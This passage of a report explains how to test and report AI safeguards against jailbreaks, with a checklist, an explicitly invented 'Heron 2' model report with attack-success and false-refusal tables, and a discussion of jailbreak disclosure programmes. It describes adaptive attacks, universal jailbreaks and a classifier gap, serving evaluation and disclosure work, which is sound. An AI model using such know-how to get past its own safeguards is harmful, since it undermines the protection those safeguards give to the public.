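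Clymer and colleagues also want red-teaming to continue after release, with a rule that the developer responds within a month when the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time to respond. They acknowledge that a month is arbitrary and would be too long if an attacker could cause the harm in days. The month also starts only when someone notices the problem, and Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on one route for 11 months.

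### What official guidance covers

The most relevant American guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is still a draft. It advises developers to record each red team's goal, expertise, resources, access, time and results, as well as the team's own interpretation of those results. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and NIST's list of AI updates includes no later version of the draft.

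NIST's more recent publications cover related subjects. A January 2026 draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, includes a section on analysing and reporting results, but it concerns automated benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistical models, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can misstate their uncertainty. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

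Two further drafts appeared in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) updates NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences and is open for comment until 18 December. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and covers how to measure what a model adds to people's abilities, which is one of the most important inputs to a misuse safety case.

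The EU's code of practice has a section on safety and security. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers companies a sample safety framework that links to the code. The framework has headings for model reports and their updates, incident response, record keeping and public documentation. A safeguard evaluation would naturally go in the model report, and a new jailbreak could be a reason to update it.

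### A reporting checklist

Readers need the following information to interpret a test of adversarial training or an output filter.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, filters, thresholds and system prompt, with the test dates | A company can change a service without changing its name |
| Threat model | A defence can stop a stranger and fail against someone who sees its confidence scores |
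| Attacks, and the effort spent adapting them to this defence | An attack that ignores the defence can make a weak one look strong |
| Budget in queries, hours, money and computing power | Most attacks succeed more often with a larger budget |
| Grader, its instructions and its error rates | When attacks rarely succeed, grading errors can outnumber successes |
| Counts, with intervals | No successes in 20 attempts and none in 2,000 are both 0% |
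| False refusals, on ordinary requests and on harmless ones that resemble attacks | A system that refuses everything stops every attack |
| Results with each defence removed | The total does not show which defence did the work |
| Unsuccessful and abandoned attacks | Readers can see what the testers tried, and others need not repeat it |
| Conflicts of interest | A tester may gain from a particular result |

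A report can easily omit how much effort went into adapting an attack, which readers would find hard to guess. Wang and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on DataFilter nearly always failed, while a borrowed one usually succeeded, yet "We ran an adaptive attack" describes both cases. A better description would give the number of versions tried, the hours spent on them, whether the attackers had read the defence's code, and whether the attack passed the checks that image researchers developed to detect a faulty search.

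GovAI recommends reporting a separate result for each major way of offering a model, since customers on different platforms or access tiers may face different safeguards. A single result for "the model" could hide an unfiltered version.

Conflicts of interest can weaken an attack without anyone cheating. A red-teamer who owns shares in the developer loses money if a jailbreak delays the release, so Clymer and colleagues would exclude such people and pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for success. But a bonus tempts contractors to pass off weak answers as successes, so someone else should grade the answers.

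### Removing each defence in turn

To measure what adversarial training and an output filter each contribute, a developer needs results for four versions of the system: with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both.

A developer can measure a filter's effect by switching it off, but measuring the effect of adversarial training requires a second model, trained in the same way with an equal number of ordinary refusal examples in place of the adversarial ones. An older model, such as Gemini 2.0 in Google's comparison, is a poor substitute because it differs in other ways too.

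The testers should also run the attack from scratch against each version, because reusing prompts that beat the unguarded model would be only a static test.

If adversarial training and the output filter stop the same attacks, training can help a lot without the filter but only a little with it. Developers should therefore report results with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both, instead of a single figure for each defence. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to run these tests.

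### A model report

Heron 2 and everything in this report are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Heron 2, build 2.3, with output filter 7 set to block at a score of 0.6; tested 3–21 August 2026 |
| Requirement | Set on 1 July: the search attack achieves at most 5% of goals, and the red team finds no universal jailbreak in 200 hours |
| Threat model | A user wants help with cybercrime, sees only text, and knows that a filter exists but not how it works |
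| Attacks | An automated search that two engineers spent 60 hours adapting to the full system, plus 10 hours for each other version; five red-teamers looking for universal jailbreaks in the full system |
| Budget | Search: up to 50 queries for each of 300 goals, repeated for each version. Red team: 200 hours and 300 attempts, each applying one method to the same 20 goals |
| Definition of success | Search: a specific, usable answer to the goal. Red team: such answers to at least 15 of the 20 goals |
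| Grader | A language model. People checked every success it recorded and the highest-scored remaining answer for every other goal. For the full system, they rejected 9 of 41 successes and added 4 |
| False refusals | Full system: 4 of 10,000 ordinary requests (0.04%; 95% interval 0.02–0.10%). Results for 500 harmless security questions are below |
| Unsuccessful attacks | In pilot tests, random-looking strings and ciphers each achieved none of 30 goals, and the engineers dropped them |
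| Conflicts of interest | The developer employs both engineers and paid the red-teamers. One red-teamer owns shares in the company. The developer could delay this report by 60 days but not change it |

The search attack and the harmless questions gave these results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Adversarial training | Output filter | Goals achieved, out of 300 | Harmless security questions refused, out of 500 |
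|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 270: 90% (86–93%) | 10: 2% (1–4%) |
| Yes | No | 120: 40% (35–46%) | 40: 8% (6–11%) |
| No | Yes | 45: 15% (11–19%) | 20: 4% (3–6%) |
| Yes | Yes | 36: 12% (9–16%) | 50: 10% (8–13%) |

*Conclusion.* Heron 2 failed the first requirement and met the second. The search attack achieved 36 of 300 goals within 50 queries each. Five red-teamers with text-only access found no universal jailbreak in 300 attempts, and their best method worked on 9 of 20 goals. The test did not cover other kinds of misuse, or attackers who can see the filter's scores or the model's weights.

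### Reading the four combinations

Without the filter, adversarial training reduced the number of goals attackers achieved from 270 to 120. With the filter, it reduced the number only from 45 to 36. If it had reduced the number by the same proportion in both cases, attackers would have achieved about 20 goals against the full system. The training was evidently less effective against attacks that got past the filter.

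Even the reduction from 45 to 36 is uncertain. Suppose the attacks achieved 15 goals only without the training and six only with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

With the output filter on, adversarial training raised false refusals on harmless security questions from 4% to 10%. A developer who saw only the filtered results might reasonably drop the training, without knowing that it would reduce the share of goals an attacker achieves from about 90% to 40% if the filter failed. Whether this protection is worth the extra refusals depends on how often the filter is likely to be off or bypassed, which this experiment did not measure.

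### Wording the conclusion

The red-team result supports the statement "no success in 300 attempts by these attackers with this access", but not the claim that Heron 2 is "robust". That word omits the attacker and the budget, so readers may imagine a much broader test.

The result also does not show that at most 1% of future attempts will succeed, because the five red-teamers' attempts were not independent or randomly sampled from the attacks people will use in practice.

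| Result | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The search achieved 36 of 300 goals | "The search achieved 12% of goals within 50 queries each, against a limit of 5%" | "The defences do not work" |
| Training reduced successes from 45 to 36 with the filter on | "The test was too small to show whether training helps when the filter is on" | "Training cuts successful attacks by 20%" |
| An updated filter stopped a reported jailbreak and 47 of 50 new variants | "The update stopped the original and 47 of 50 variants; three still worked" | "The developer has fixed the jailbreak" |

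A report that a defence failed should be as precise as a report that it held. "Heron 2 jailbroken" could mean that the model gave one mildly improper answer once, or that anyone can get complete harmful instructions on demand. The tester should state the model version, the family of attack, how many goals the attack achieved, how complete the answers were and how much effort it took. It also helps to repeat the attack and report how often it works. If the tester can see which defences let the attack through, naming them will help the developer know what to repair.

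A report can also overstate a failure. The search succeeded on 12% of goals against the full system and 90% against the undefended model, so it would be wrong to call the defences useless.

### What to withhold and whom to tell first

A report can include all of this without teaching anyone how to carry out the attack. Readers need the type of attack, the access, the resources used and the counts, but not the working prompts or the harmful answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute draft allows developers to share sensitive details only with suitable recipients, such as national security authorities.

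The tester should tell the affected developer first, but there is often no good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

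OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without permission, even resolved ones, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a researcher may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

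Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer can respond, criminals can use it immediately. UK AISI accepts that details of safeguards can be commercially sensitive. Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

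They also suspect that companies stay silent out of self-interest, because a record of known weaknesses could help someone sue for negligence and a successful jailbreak is bad publicity. They offer no direct evidence that either motive explains a particular company's silence, and Gleave has an interest in the subject as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But the danger of early publication does little to justify a confidentiality rule that continues after the weakness is fixed.

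Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an independent appeal.
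- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

The second change could help attackers, because a rubric detailed enough to grade an answer about a biological weapon may list facts that they lack. A developer could publish the general criteria and show the detailed rubric only to vetted experts.

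Anthropic already runs a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. Submitters can tell other affected companies about it, and can publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel doesn't cover weapons.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and alert every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. The clearinghouse would then help the researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each developer took. Delaying publication is less useful for a model with public weights, since the developer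 cannot repair downloaded copies.

The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center. Developers do not have to respond to these reports.
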